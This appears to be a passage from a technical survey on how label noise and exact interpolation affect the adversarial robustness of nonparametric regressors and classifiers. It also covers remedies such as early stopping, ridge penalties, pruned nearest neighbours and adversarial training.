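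The curse of sample size appears in the results for the second function, x + cos(3x), at r = 0.1. As the sample grew from 80 to 300 points, the error of the ordinary local polynomial fell from 0.191 to 0.121, while the error of the version with singular weights rose from 1.233 to 2.246. The average number of training points in reach rose from 4 to 15. By the same calculation as before, the noisy labels alone should produce errors of about 1.17 and 2.20.

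### The Auto MPG study

Peng and Yang also trained a neural network on Auto MPG, a standard data set for predicting the fuel economy of 392 cars. They used 300 cars for training and the other 92 for testing, and repeated the random split 100 times. The network had three hidden layers with 512, 256 and 128 units and trained for up to 1,000 epochs (passes over the training data). They scaled the continuous inputs to the range from 0 to 1 and let the adversary change each coordinate by up to r.

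With only weight and horsepower as inputs, the median test error rose from 0.595 at epoch 30 to 0.681 at epoch 1,000, an increase of 14%. Over the same period, the adversarial error at r = 0.1 rose from 1.313 to 3.042. Continued training therefore increased the error much more under attack, as the theory predicts for a network that fits more and more of the noise.

An adversary with this radius can choose from many labels. If the 300 training inputs were spread evenly over the unit square, about 12 would fall within the radius. The typical number is probably higher, because weight and horsepower are strongly related, which makes the real inputs more concentrated.

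With all predictors, which Peng and Yang count as seven dimensions, both errors were lower and the adversarial error rose less. They take this as evidence that higher dimension helps. But the extra predictors also explain more of the differences in fuel economy, which leaves less unexplained variation to act as label noise. The experiment changes the dimension and the noise together, so it can't separate their effects. A cleaner test would add uninformative inputs, or add known noise to the labels and vary its size.

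A further limitation of the study is that the adversarial error compares predictions with the observed labels, because the true regression function for these cars is unknown. The error also includes legitimate changes in the prediction, since a heavier car should have a lower predicted fuel economy. These changes probably explain much of the gap between 0.595 and 1.313 at epoch 30, before the network had fitted much noise. The later increase is more relevant evidence, but its size is uncertain because the final adversarial error has a standard error of 1.213.

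### Later work

Papers since January 2026 have extended the theory rather than disputed it. When Hou and colleagues carried the benchmark over to Sobolev classes, they found that if the Sobolev order is at most d/2, the target may be unbounded, and no single estimator can attain the optimal rate for all radii at once.

A result on deep networks helps locate the cause of the damage. *Optimal Deep Nonparametric Regression with Uniformly Bounded Lipschitz Constants* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies deep ReLU networks trained with a penalty on a product of layer norms, which limits the network's maximum slope. For sufficiently smooth targets, the excess risk converges at the optimal rate up to a logarithmic factor, while the expected slope stays bounded as the sample and the depth grow. The bounded slope gives these networks robustness guarantees.

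Such a network cannot keep interpolating noisy labels, because every exact interpolator of random inputs has a slope of order σn^(2/d) somewhere. Shi and colleagues' networks therefore don't contradict Peng and Yang's corollary. Deep networks can be both accurate and robust in this setting if they don't fit the noise.

In *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026) describe the January result more cautiously than its abstract did, writing that exact interpolation "can be suboptimal" under small attacks. Their own theorems concern classification without an interpolation constraint. In that setting, a small perturbation can flip a prediction by moving the input across the boundary between two classes, even if the classifier has fitted no noise.

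## Noisy labels in classification

Suppose label noise in a two-class problem flips each of the n training labels independently with probability η. An interpolating classifier fits every label, so it predicts the wrong class at about ηn training points. The wrong region around each of them can be tiny, even a single point. An adversary only has to move a test input into one such region to cause an error, and having several within reach does no further damage.

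The adversarial risk of a classifier is the probability that some input within distance r of X receives a class other than the true class of X. Take a thousand uniform points on the unit interval again, with the same true class everywhere and η = 0.1, so that about 100 labels are wrong. A classifier that predicts the true class except exactly at those points has no ordinary error. Its adversarial risk is about

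1 − exp(−2ηnr),

which is 2% at r = 0.0001, 18% at 0.001 and 86% at 0.01. No interpolator of these labels can do better. In the regression example every label was noisy, and a radius of 0.0001 was enough to reach one from 18% of inputs. Now nine labels in ten are correct and harmless, so the adversary needs ten times the radius. In d dimensions, the radius at which Peng and Yang found that convergence fails becomes (ηn)^(−1/d), the typical spacing between wrong labels.

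Zhang and colleagues bound the excess error under attack of any classifier, interpolating or not. They define this excess as the classifier's error under attack, measured against the observed test labels, minus the error of the best classifier without an attack. It is at most the sum of the classifier's ordinary excess error and the probability that it predicts both classes somewhere within r of the input, and at least half that sum. For the classifier above, the ordinary excess error is zero, so all the excess error under attack comes from inputs near an isolated wrong prediction.

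### Errors close to every input

In *Overfitting or perfect fitting?*, Belkin and colleagues prove that, with enough noisy training data, an interpolating classifier is likely to make wrong predictions near every input. They assume that the inputs have a positive density on a closed and bounded region, and that both labels have positive probability everywhere in it. Let Aₙ be the set of inputs where an interpolating classifier trained on n examples disagrees with the best possible classifier. If the interpolating classifier is consistent, the probability of Aₙ tends to zero as n grows (leaving aside inputs where both labels are equally likely). Yet for any ε > 0, the probability that every input in the region is within ε of Aₙ tends to one.

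The proof starts by covering the region with finitely many balls of radius ε. For each ball, a random training point has a positive probability q of landing in it with a label that differs from the best prediction. The chance that none of n training points does so is (1 − q)ⁿ. Because there are finitely many balls, the sum of these chances tends to zero as n grows, so the probability that every ball contains such a point tends to one. An interpolator reproduces the point's label, so the point is in Aₙ. Every input in the region shares a ball with one of these points and is therefore at most 2ε away from it.

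This part of the proof doesn't use consistency, so the conclusion also holds for the ordinary nearest-neighbour rule. Consistency only ensures that random inputs rarely fall in the wrong regions.

The theorem gives no sample size. In the example with 100 mislabelled points on the unit interval, the largest gap between neighbouring mislabelled points is typically about 0.05, so nearly every input is within 0.03 of one. In higher dimensions, getting this close requires far more data.

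### How many samples it takes

Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020), in *How benign is benign overfitting?*, proved a finite-sample version. They assume that K balls of radius r/2 together contain a share c₁ of the inputs, that each contains at least c₂/K, and that each contains inputs of only one true class. If

n ≥ (K/(ηc₂)) log(K/δ),

then with probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier that fits the noisy labels has an adversarial risk of at least c₁. At this sample size, each ball has a chance of at most δ/K of containing no wrong label. Once a ball contains one, the adversary can reach it from anywhere in the ball.

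It is unclear whether real data contain such balls, particularly ones without a mixture of classes. Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A Law of Adversarial Risk, Interpolation, and Label Noise*, remove both assumptions. Let N be the number of balls of radius r/2 needed to cover all possible inputs. If

n ≥ (8N/η) log(2N/δ),

then with probability at least 1 − δ, every interpolating classifier has an adversarial risk of at least 1/4.

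The proof uses only the more common true class, which makes up at least half of the inputs. It discards every ball that contains less than 1/(2N) of that class. The discarded balls together contain less than half of the class, so the remaining balls contain at least a quarter of all inputs. With high probability, at least n/4 training points belong to the class. Each has probability at least η/(2N) of landing in a given remaining ball with a wrong label, so the probability that the ball gets no wrong label is at most exp(−ηn/(8N)), which equals δ/(2N) at the stated sample size. Summing this bound over the remaining balls completes the proof.

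For example, suppose the inputs are uniform on the unit square and the adversary can change each coordinate by up to 0.1. The balls are then squares with sides of 0.1, and N = 100. With η = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the theorem requires about 66,000 training points. If the true class is the same everywhere, we can compute the lowest possible risk directly. On average, it reaches 1/4 at about 80 points and 96% at 1,000. The theorem requires many more points because it covers every input distribution and needs enough points for all the remaining balls to contain a wrong label.

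Paleka and Sanyal's result also applies when the balls cover only part of the inputs. If that part has probability μ, the guaranteed risk is at least μ/4 and the required sample size is (8N/(μη)) log(2N/δ). Suppose a tenth of the inputs lie in a single cube with sides of length r. One ball covers the cube, so about 3,000 training points guarantee a risk of at least 2.5% in any number of dimensions. The number of dimensions therefore affects the required sample size only through how concentrated the inputs are.

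### Robust interpolation in high dimension

If the inputs fill a cube, N grows exponentially with the dimension. Paleka and Sanyal prove that no bound that holds for all interpolators and distributions can avoid this growth. In their counterexample, the inputs are spread uniformly over the unit sphere in d dimensions, and the true class depends on whether the first coordinate exceeds 1/2. For any noise rate below 1 and any radius below 1/4, with high probability some classifier fits 1.01ᵈ noisy labels and has adversarial risk that tends to zero as d grows.

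This classifier again equals the truth except at the training points. An adversary can succeed only if the input is close to a training point or to the true class boundary. In high dimension, two random points on the sphere are almost perpendicular, so they are about 1.4 apart and rarely within 1/4 of each other. For d = 784, a given training point lies within 1/4 of a random input with probability below 10⁻⁴⁷⁰, so the argument also holds for samples much larger than 1.01ᵈ, which is about 2,400.

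The example is close to a one-class problem. At d = 784 the first coordinate has a standard deviation of about 0.036, so it almost never exceeds 1/2. A boundary through the middle of the sphere would make the true classifier itself vulnerable, because almost every input would be within 1/4 of the boundary. The example still shows that an interpolator can fit wrong labels almost harmlessly when the training points are far enough apart. Trained models can also do this in some high-dimensional settings. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) reviews proofs that linear classifiers and two-layer networks can overfit benignly and have nearly optimal robust error when trained on adversarially perturbed inputs. For the linear classifiers, the perturbations must be moderate.

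The volume argument is therefore of little use for images. For MNIST, whose digit images have 784 pixels, and a radius of 0.2, Paleka and Sanyal estimate that their theorem needs about 10⁷⁸⁴ samples. (Five intervals of length 0.2 cover each pixel's range, so N is 5⁷⁸⁴, or about 10⁵⁴⁸, which is still far too many to collect.) But with 50,000 training images, Sanyal and colleagues had already found that as they raised the share of random labels, their network's error under attack rose sharply, while its ordinary test error grew much more slowly.

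Real images don't fill the cube, so the true covering number could be far smaller. Paleka and Sanyal check this against measurements on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. If the photographs had k effective dimensions, the risk would depend on ηrᵏ, where η is the noise rate and r is the perturbation radius. A network's adversarial error was 80% both at η = 0.7 and r = 0.001 and at η = 0.1 and r = 0.004. Setting ηrᵏ equal in the two cases gives 4ᵏ = 7, so k is about 1.4, which is implausibly low for photographs. The calculation attributes all the error to label noise, but networks trained on clean labels are vulnerable to perturbations too, so the exact value of k means little.

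### Errors where there are no data

In a smaller experiment, Sanyal and colleagues took one image of a 0 and one of a 1, made 4,000 training images by adding independent Gaussian noise to every pixel, and flipped some of the labels. With a pixel noise variance of 1, the test error stayed near zero over a range of flip rates, but the error rose sharply when an attack could change each pixel by up to 0.25.

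They see this as agreeing with their theorem, but the dense balls it relies on don't exist here. Two such images of the same digit typically differ by more than 4 in at least one pixel, so the adversary could not reach any training image. Fitting the wrong labels must therefore have changed the network's predictions far from the mislabelled images. The adversarial examples did lie close to the mislabelled training points in the network's internal features, so the relevant distances may be between features rather than pixels.

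Paleka and Sanyal suggest an explanation based on inductive bias, a learning method's tendency to prefer some of the functions that fit the data over others. In their example, all inputs lie on a horizontal line in the plane, and the misclassified region at each mislabelled point is shaped like a T. The region meets the line only at that point, but widens into a bar slightly above the line, within the adversary's reach. Every input below the bar is therefore vulnerable, although the ordinary error is zero. On a line of length 1 with r = 0.01, five isolated misclassified points make at most 10% of inputs vulnerable, whereas five bars of width 0.2 could make all of them vulnerable. Paleka and Sanyal don't claim that networks produce this exact shape.

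They conjecture that for networks with one hidden layer of k units, a sample size of poly(k, d)/η is enough to force a constant adversarial risk. The conjecture is only interesting if the polynomial is small. A ReLU network of this kind has about kd weights and, by a standard counting argument, cannot fit many more than kd/η noisy labels, up to logarithmic factors. For larger samples, no such network interpolates, so the statement holds trivially.

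### Which labels are wrong

These theorems all assume that label errors are random. In poisoning, by contrast, someone chooses which labels to corrupt. Paleka and Sanyal show that random errors cause at least half the adversarial risk of the worst poisoning at the same noise rate, provided that the adversary can perturb inputs twice as far and the sample is larger by a logarithmic factor.

Label errors concentrated on rare kinds of input can be far less harmful. Suppose half the inputs fall in 10 intervals and the other half in 10,000 others, all of length 1/2 and well separated. With 1,000 training points, a noise rate of 10% and a perturbation radius of 0.1, random label errors make about 40% of inputs vulnerable for any interpolator. If the same number of errors occur only in the 10,000 intervals, at least one interpolator leaves only about 0.2% of inputs vulnerable.

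Human mistakes may resemble the second case. Paleka and Sanyal trained networks on a version of CIFAR-10 that gave each image the majority label from three people. About 9% of these labels were wrong. The network that interpolated them was almost as robust as one trained on the original labels, while random errors at the same rate reduced robustness more. The images that people mislabelled also tended to be atypical for their class. Experiments with random flips may therefore overstate the harm from label noise in practice.

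Later surveys disagree about whether memorization makes networks less robust. *Memorization in deep learning* (2024) concludes that it does not seem responsible for adversarial vulnerability, whereas *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) states that memorizing mislabelled examples hurts robustness. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as memorization. The 2024 survey mostly discusses atypical examples, and fitting an atypical example with a correct label does not create a wrong prediction at that point. The survey also reports that memorizing examples that resemble another class is harmful. Sanyal and colleagues themselves found that removing noisy labels is not enough to make a network robust.

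### Nearest neighbours

*Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples* (Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri, 2017) studies classifiers that predict by majority vote among the k nearest training labels. If k stays fixed and both labels have positive probability around an input, for example because some labels are wrong, the distance from that input to the nearest point with a different prediction tends to zero as the sample grows. Only the k = 1 rule interpolates, so a classifier can have this weakness without fitting every training label.

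As the training set grows, a small ball around the input eventually contains many separate groups of k neighbouring points, including one with all positive labels and one with all negative labels. A larger k only delays this. With 10% noise and k = 5, about 0.9% of groups have a majority of wrong labels, so the adversary may need several hundred training points within reach, compared with about ten for k = 1.

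If k grows at least as fast as √(dn log n), the rule becomes robust wherever the best classifier is robust. Wang and colleagues leave open whether k must be this large. Away from class boundaries, a simple count shows that a much smaller k is enough when the noise rate is constant and below 1/2. In the plane, discs can select at most about n³/6 different groups from n points. With a million points, 10% noise and k = 91, the chance that any disc containing exactly 91 points has a majority of wrong labels is below 0.1%. Wang and colleagues' formula gives a k of about 5,300, ignoring constants.

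Another option is to keep k = 1 but remove conflicting training points. In *Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2019) keep the largest subset in which points with different labels are at least 2r apart, a method they call adversarial pruning. They link every pair of differently labelled points closer than 2r, then remove the fewest points that break all the links. For two classes, fast matching algorithms find an exact solution. In the one-dimensional example with r = 0.01, a wrongly labelled point has on average about 36 correctly labelled points within 2r, so removing it takes out far fewer points than removing those neighbours. Pruning would therefore delete almost exactly the 100 wrongly labelled points.

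Wang and colleagues had considered this approach but found the largest separated subset too unstable. Their version first keeps the points whose labels clearly agree with a larger neighbourhood, then adds as many others as the separation allows.

Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri (2020), in *When are Non-Parametric Methods Robust?*, prove that pruning works in the large-sample limit. They measure the share of test points that a classifier labels correctly and whose predicted label does not change within distance r. After pruning, nearest-neighbour rules with k/n tending to zero attain the highest possible share, up to an arbitrarily small reduction in r. Kernel-weighted votes do too if their weights decay faster than any power of the distance. Both rules succeed without pruning if the classes are more than 2r apart.

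Histogram classifiers, which take a majority vote in each cell of a grid, can fail even then. Suppose half the inputs are labeled positive and lie between 0 and 0.25, and the other half are labeled negative and lie between 0.5 and 1. The cell from 0.25 to 0.5 is empty, and the classifier labels it negative by default. At r = 0.1 the adversary can push every positive input above 0.15 into that cell, causing errors on 20% of all inputs. This happens without label noise, and even though the histogram's ordinary error tends to zero. As with the T-shaped regions, the errors lie where there are no data, so they don't affect ordinary test error.

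Nearest neighbours also did well on MNIST, where the classes are far apart. In *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (2018), their accuracy was 78% under perturbations of up to 0.5 per pixel, while that of a robustly trained network fell to 0%. Pruned rules do less well when classes overlap. Zhang and colleagues compared several methods on 569 breast tumours, using three measurements of cell nuclei. Averaged over attack radii from 0 to 0.08, the test error was 8.9% for pruned nearest neighbours, 9.6% for the rule of Wang and colleagues, and 6.4% for a local polynomial classifier, which smooths over the labels with a bandwidth chosen for robustness.

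## What must be given up to regain robustness

An estimator trained on noisy labels can regain robustness to small input perturbations only if it no longer fits the noise, but it can keep the same kernel. Hou and colleagues prove that gradient flow with the ReLU tangent kernel attains the optimal adversarial rate if it stops early enough, even though the same kernel's interpolant has a diverging adversarial risk.

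### Stopping before the noise

Their theorem assumes that the target has a bounded Sobolev norm of some order s > d/2. Training stops at the time

t∗ = n^((d + 1)/(2s + d)).

If training stops at time t∗, the adversarial risk is at most a constant times the benchmark, n^(−2s/(2s + d)) + r^(2 min(1, s)). A sufficiently wide network trained for the same time satisfies the same bound, up to a constant. For n = 1000, d = 1 and s = 1, t∗ is about 100, ignoring constants. By the earlier estimates, harmful overfitting begins at a training time of around a million, and the divergence theorem applies only after 10²¹.

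Early stopping works much like a ridge penalty. If μ is an eigenvalue of the kernel matrix, gradient flow has fitted a share

1 − exp(−tμ/n)

of the corresponding component of the labels by time t. Ridge regression with λ = 1/t fits a share μ/(μ + n/t). Both shares are close to 1 when μ/n is far above 1/t and close to 0 when it is far below. For the tangent kernel, the i-th value of μ/n falls like i^(−(d + 1)/d), so by time t∗ the estimator has learned roughly the first n^(d/(2s + d)) components. In the example that is ten out of a thousand.

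The norm stays bounded for the same reason. Noise in the i-th component adds about i^(2s/d)σ²/n to the squared Sobolev norm, so noise in the first N components adds about N^(1 + 2s/d)σ²/n. The total is about σ² with N = 10 and about a million times σ² with all thousand components.

A bounded norm limits what an adversary can do. In one dimension, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality shows that the squared change in a function g between x and any point within r of it is at most r times the integral of g′² over the interval from x − r to x + r. Averaging over uniform inputs counts each point of the unit interval at most 2r times, so

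E[ sup (g(x′) − g(X))² ] ≤ 2r² ∫ g′(x)² dx.

Hou and colleagues prove a similar inequality in higher dimensions for every s > d/2. Perturbing the input therefore adds only a term of order r² to the ordinary error (or r^(2s) if s < 1), and the benchmark already contains that term. For an interpolator with narrow spikes, the integral is in the billions, so the inequality is useless.

For the thousand points of pure noise with σ = 1, we can roughly model the stopped estimator as a least-squares fit of the first ten cosine waves on the interval. Its excess risk is about 0.01, and its adversarial risk at r = 0.01 is about 0.013, compared with 4.9 for the interpolators. Its training error is still about 99% of the noise variance.

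The theorem is stated for all s > d/2, but its proof takes the ordinary convergence rate from earlier work that requires the kernel's orthogonal functions to approximate the target well. If s is well above (d + 1)/2, this requirement also restricts how the target behaves at the edges of the cube. In one dimension, a very smooth target that violates these edge conditions is no easier to learn than one with s = 3/2.

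The stopping time does not depend on the attack radius r, so one choice works for every radius, up to constant factors. Those factors can matter in practice. In the Auto MPG study with two predictors, Peng and Yang found that the median clean error was lowest at epoch 30, while the adversarial errors were lowest at epoch 20. Choosing the stopping time on clean held-out data may therefore mean training somewhat too long for robustness.

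### Ridge regression with a guaranteed norm

Early stopping keeps the norm bounded on average over training sets. Hou and colleagues also construct an estimator whose norm never exceeds a fixed limit L. They fit kernel ridge regression with λ of order n^(−2s/(2s + d)) and replace the result with the closest function whose Sobolev norm is at most L. The functions that satisfy this bound form a convex set containing the target, so the projection cannot move the estimate farther from the target. The method requires knowing both s and L.

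For s ≤ d/2, a bounded norm is not enough, because a tall, narrow spike can have almost no norm. Hou and colleagues therefore add a third step that removes all frequencies above 1/r and keeps those below 1/(2r) unchanged. The remaining function has no features much narrower than r, so its largest value near an input cannot, on average, be much above its typical size. The removed part has a mean square of order at most r^(2s), which the benchmark already allows.

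### Unknown smoothness and unknown radius

Both constructions use the smoothness s, which is rarely known. Hou and colleagues also give a version that needs only a range for s. This version fits ridge regression with a series of penalties, each half the previous one, and picks the largest penalty whose estimate differs from all the less regularized ones by no more than noise could cause. This is Lepski's method, a standard way to adapt to unknown smoothness. The estimator then removes the high frequencies as before, and returns zero if the result is implausibly large or variable.

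Its risk is within a factor of log⁵ n of the benchmark. That factor is about 16,000 for n = 1,000, so the theorem describes only very large samples. The cut-off frequency still depends on r.

When s ≤ d/2, no estimator can do without r entirely. Hou and colleagues prove this with a target that behaves like

log(log(1/‖x − x₀‖))

near some point x₀. The function is infinite at x₀ but rises extremely slowly. It is about 3 at a distance of 10⁻¹⁰ and still below 8 at a distance of 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. An estimator that attains the benchmark at every radius must converge to this target in mean square, so near x₀ it eventually exceeds any given height. An adversary with a fixed radius can then move all inputs in a neighbourhood of x₀ to that peak. The risk grows without limit as n increases, whereas the benchmark settles at r^(2s) or r². In this case the spike belongs to the target rather than the noise, and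 the estimator needs to know r to decide how much of it to flatten.

Hölder targets have a fixed bound on their size, which rules out such peaks. For these targets, Peng and Yang construct an estimator that does not require knowing the smoothness β or the radius r. It fits local polynomials with a range of bandwidths and applies Lepski's method separately in each small cell of the cube, choosing the widest bandwidth whose fit agrees with the fit at every narrower bandwidth h to within a tolerance of order √(log n/(nhᵈ)). The logarithm in the tolerance makes the estimate accurate at all nearby points simultaneously, so an adversary gains little by choosing among them.

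The resulting adversarial risk is at most of order

r^(2 min(1, β)) + (n/log n)^(−2β/(2β + d)).

For n = 1,000, d = 1 and β = 1, the logarithm multiplies the second term by about 3.6. Knowing r and β can therefore improve the rate by at most a logarithmic factor. When there is no adversary, other methods adapt to β without losing this factor, and Peng and Yang leave open whether the loss can be avoided when there is one.

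### Removing the spikes after training

One way to repair an existing interpolator without retraining may be to average its predictions over a neighbourhood much wider than a spike. In the running example, where spikes have half-width 0.000001, averaging over all points within 0.001 reduces each spike to 0.0005 of its height. The adversarial risk at r = 0.001 falls from 1.5 to below 0.00001.

The same window does little for the straight-line interpolant, whose peaks are as wide as the gaps between training points. Its noise cancels only when the window covers many noisy labels. A window of half-width 0.05 covers about a hundred and leaves an error of about 0.01, but blurs any detail in the target on that scale.

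Hou and colleagues tried a related repair on the tangent-kernel estimator. They made many copies of each test input, added Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.1 to each copy, sorted the predictions, discarded a fraction at each end (0.35 or 0.49) and averaged the rest. Discarding 0.49 at each end gives almost the median. In one dimension the adversarial risk remained stable even after about a million units of training time, but the method performed poorly on the five-dimensional and diabetes data.

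They don't explain the failure, but it probably happens because too few labels fall within the smoothing range. With 400 points in one dimension, about 80 lie within 0.1 of a typical input. In five dimensions, the added noise has a typical length of 0.22, and a ball of that radius contains only about one training point. The predictions for all the noisy copies of an input then depend on much the same few labels, so averaging them can't remove the label noise. The diabetes inputs lie on a sphere where two random points are about 1.4 apart, while the added noise has a length of about 0.3 and also pushes inputs off the sphere.

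Blurring of the target is a less likely cause, because plain averaging with this noise would shrink the sine wave by only 4% in five dimensions, compared with 18% in one dimension, where the method worked.

With a spiky-smooth kernel, the user can restore robustness more directly by keeping the fitted weights but predicting with the smooth component alone, which is almost exactly ridge regression. If ρ is well chosen, the remaining function has a bounded norm, so the argument for early stopping also applies to it. If ρ is too small, this fails because the smooth component itself fits the noise.

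Neither repaired estimator interpolates, and the training error returns to roughly the noise variance. The lower bound for interpolators makes this unavoidable for any repair that works at perturbation radii large enough to reach many training points with noisy labels.

### Adversarial training as a norm penalty

Adversarial training builds the attack into the fitting problem by minimising the worst error when each training input may move a little. For kernel models the inner maximisation is usually intractable. Ribeiro, Vävinggren and colleagues (2025), in *Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features*, let the adversary perturb the kernel's representation of the input instead. This representation is the bump k(·, x), and the adversary may add any function with norm at most δ to it. The prediction can then change by at most δ‖f‖ in either direction, so the worst squared error at a training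 point is exactly

(|yᵢ − f(xᵢ)| + δ‖f‖)².

The training objective is the average of this over the sample. It expands into the ordinary squared error, the penalty δ²‖f‖², and a cross term that grows with both the norm and the average residual, so the penalty is stronger when the labels are noisier. Ribeiro and colleagues minimise the objective by solving a short sequence of weighted ridge regressions.

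The recommended δ for clean data is proportional to 1/√n. On noisy data in fixed dimension, a δ this large rules out interpolation. For example, with the Laplace kernel of bandwidth 1 and a thousand evenly spaced points of pure noise, the minimum-norm interpolant has a squared norm of about a million. At δ² = 1/1,000, its objective is about 1,000, whereas always predicting zero gives about 1.

The first of the method's two guarantees bounds the clean error at the training inputs by a constant times σR/√n, where R is the norm of the target. This holds even when σ is unknown, whereas ridge regression can match the bound only if σ is known. But the bound does not cover attacks, and Ribeiro and colleagues only sketch how to extend it to fresh inputs.

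The second result shows that the feature-space loss is at least as large as the loss under a real input attack, provided the attack stays within δ in the kernel's own distance. A small objective therefore certifies robustness on the training examples, but not on new ones. The certified radius can also be very small, such as about 0.005 for the Laplace kernel with bandwidth 1 and δ = 0.1. (The paper's formula gives 0.05 because the derivation omits a square root in the kernel distance.) It would be smaller still with a spiky-smooth kernel, since two inputs count as dissimilar under that kernel once they are more than a spike's width apart.

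A short derivation gives some protection at new inputs when δ stays fixed. The objective at the fitted function is at least δ²‖f̂‖², and at the target it is at most (σ + δR)², where σ is the root mean square of the noise in the sample. The fitted function has the lower objective, so

‖f̂‖ ≤ R + σ/δ

for every sample size. By the inequality from the first section, a function with a bounded norm can't change much between similar inputs, so more data can't make the estimator spikier. A larger δ gives a flatter function, but it also pulls the predictions further from the target.

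Ribeiro and colleagues measured this trade-off on the Abalone data set, where the task is to predict the age of shellfish from eight measurements. The table shows the share of variance explained on test data. A negative value means the predictions were worse than always predicting the mean.

| Training method | No attack | Total shift up to 0.1 | Each coordinate shifted up to 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
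| Ridge regression, tuned on clean data | 0.57 | 0.26 | −0.16 |
| Feature perturbations, δ proportional to 1/√n | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| Feature perturbations, δ = 0.01 | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| Feature perturbations, δ = 0.1 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Input perturbations of limited total size | 0.57 | 0.27 | −0.14 |

Cross-validated ridge regression normally leaves much of the noise unfitted, yet it did badly under the stronger attack, so avoiding interpolation is not enough to make a model robust to large perturbations. Training directly on perturbed inputs barely helped. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest this may be because the optimisation problem is harder.

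### Choosing for a given problem

Whether fitting the noise matters in an application depends mainly on how often a perturbation can reach a training point. By the earlier bound, an exact interpolator's adversarial risk is at least pσ², where p is the share of inputs with a training point within r. A practitioner can estimate p as the share of held-out inputs that have a training point within r. This estimate requires no assumption about the density and accounts for inputs that lie close to a lower-dimensional surface. The residuals of a well-tuned smooth estimator on held-out data give a rough estimate of σ².

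The table shows p for 10,000 uniform inputs when the adversary can change every coordinate by up to r. The last column is the ordinary minimax rate for β = 1, ignoring constants.

| Dimension | Change per coordinate | Minimum risk from fitting noise, as a multiple of σ² | Ordinary error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00001 | 0.18 | 0.002 |
| 2 | 0.001 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
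| 10 | 0.05 | 0.0000008 | 0.2 |

With σ = 1, fitting the noise is clearly harmful in the first three rows, and the obvious remedy is to stop early or use a ridge penalty. In the fourth row, the two errors are about equal. In the last row, removing narrow spikes would make no noticeable difference, so it is better to work on reducing the ordinary error. The third column scales with the noise variance, so with σ = 0.1 the minimum risk in the second row would be 0.0004.

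If the expected perturbations are large enough to change the target noticeably, the practitioner must also decide how flat the estimator should be. One way to set the flatness is to use a fixed δ in adversarial training and test the estimator on held-out inputs under a simulated attack. The Abalone results suggest starting with a small δ, since δ = 0.01 barely reduced clean accuracy and δ = 0.1 reduced it by a third.

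In kernel regression, giving up interpolation loses essentially no accuracy on average, because the spikes add none. A user who needs the original labels can keep them in a separate table and predict with the smooth part.
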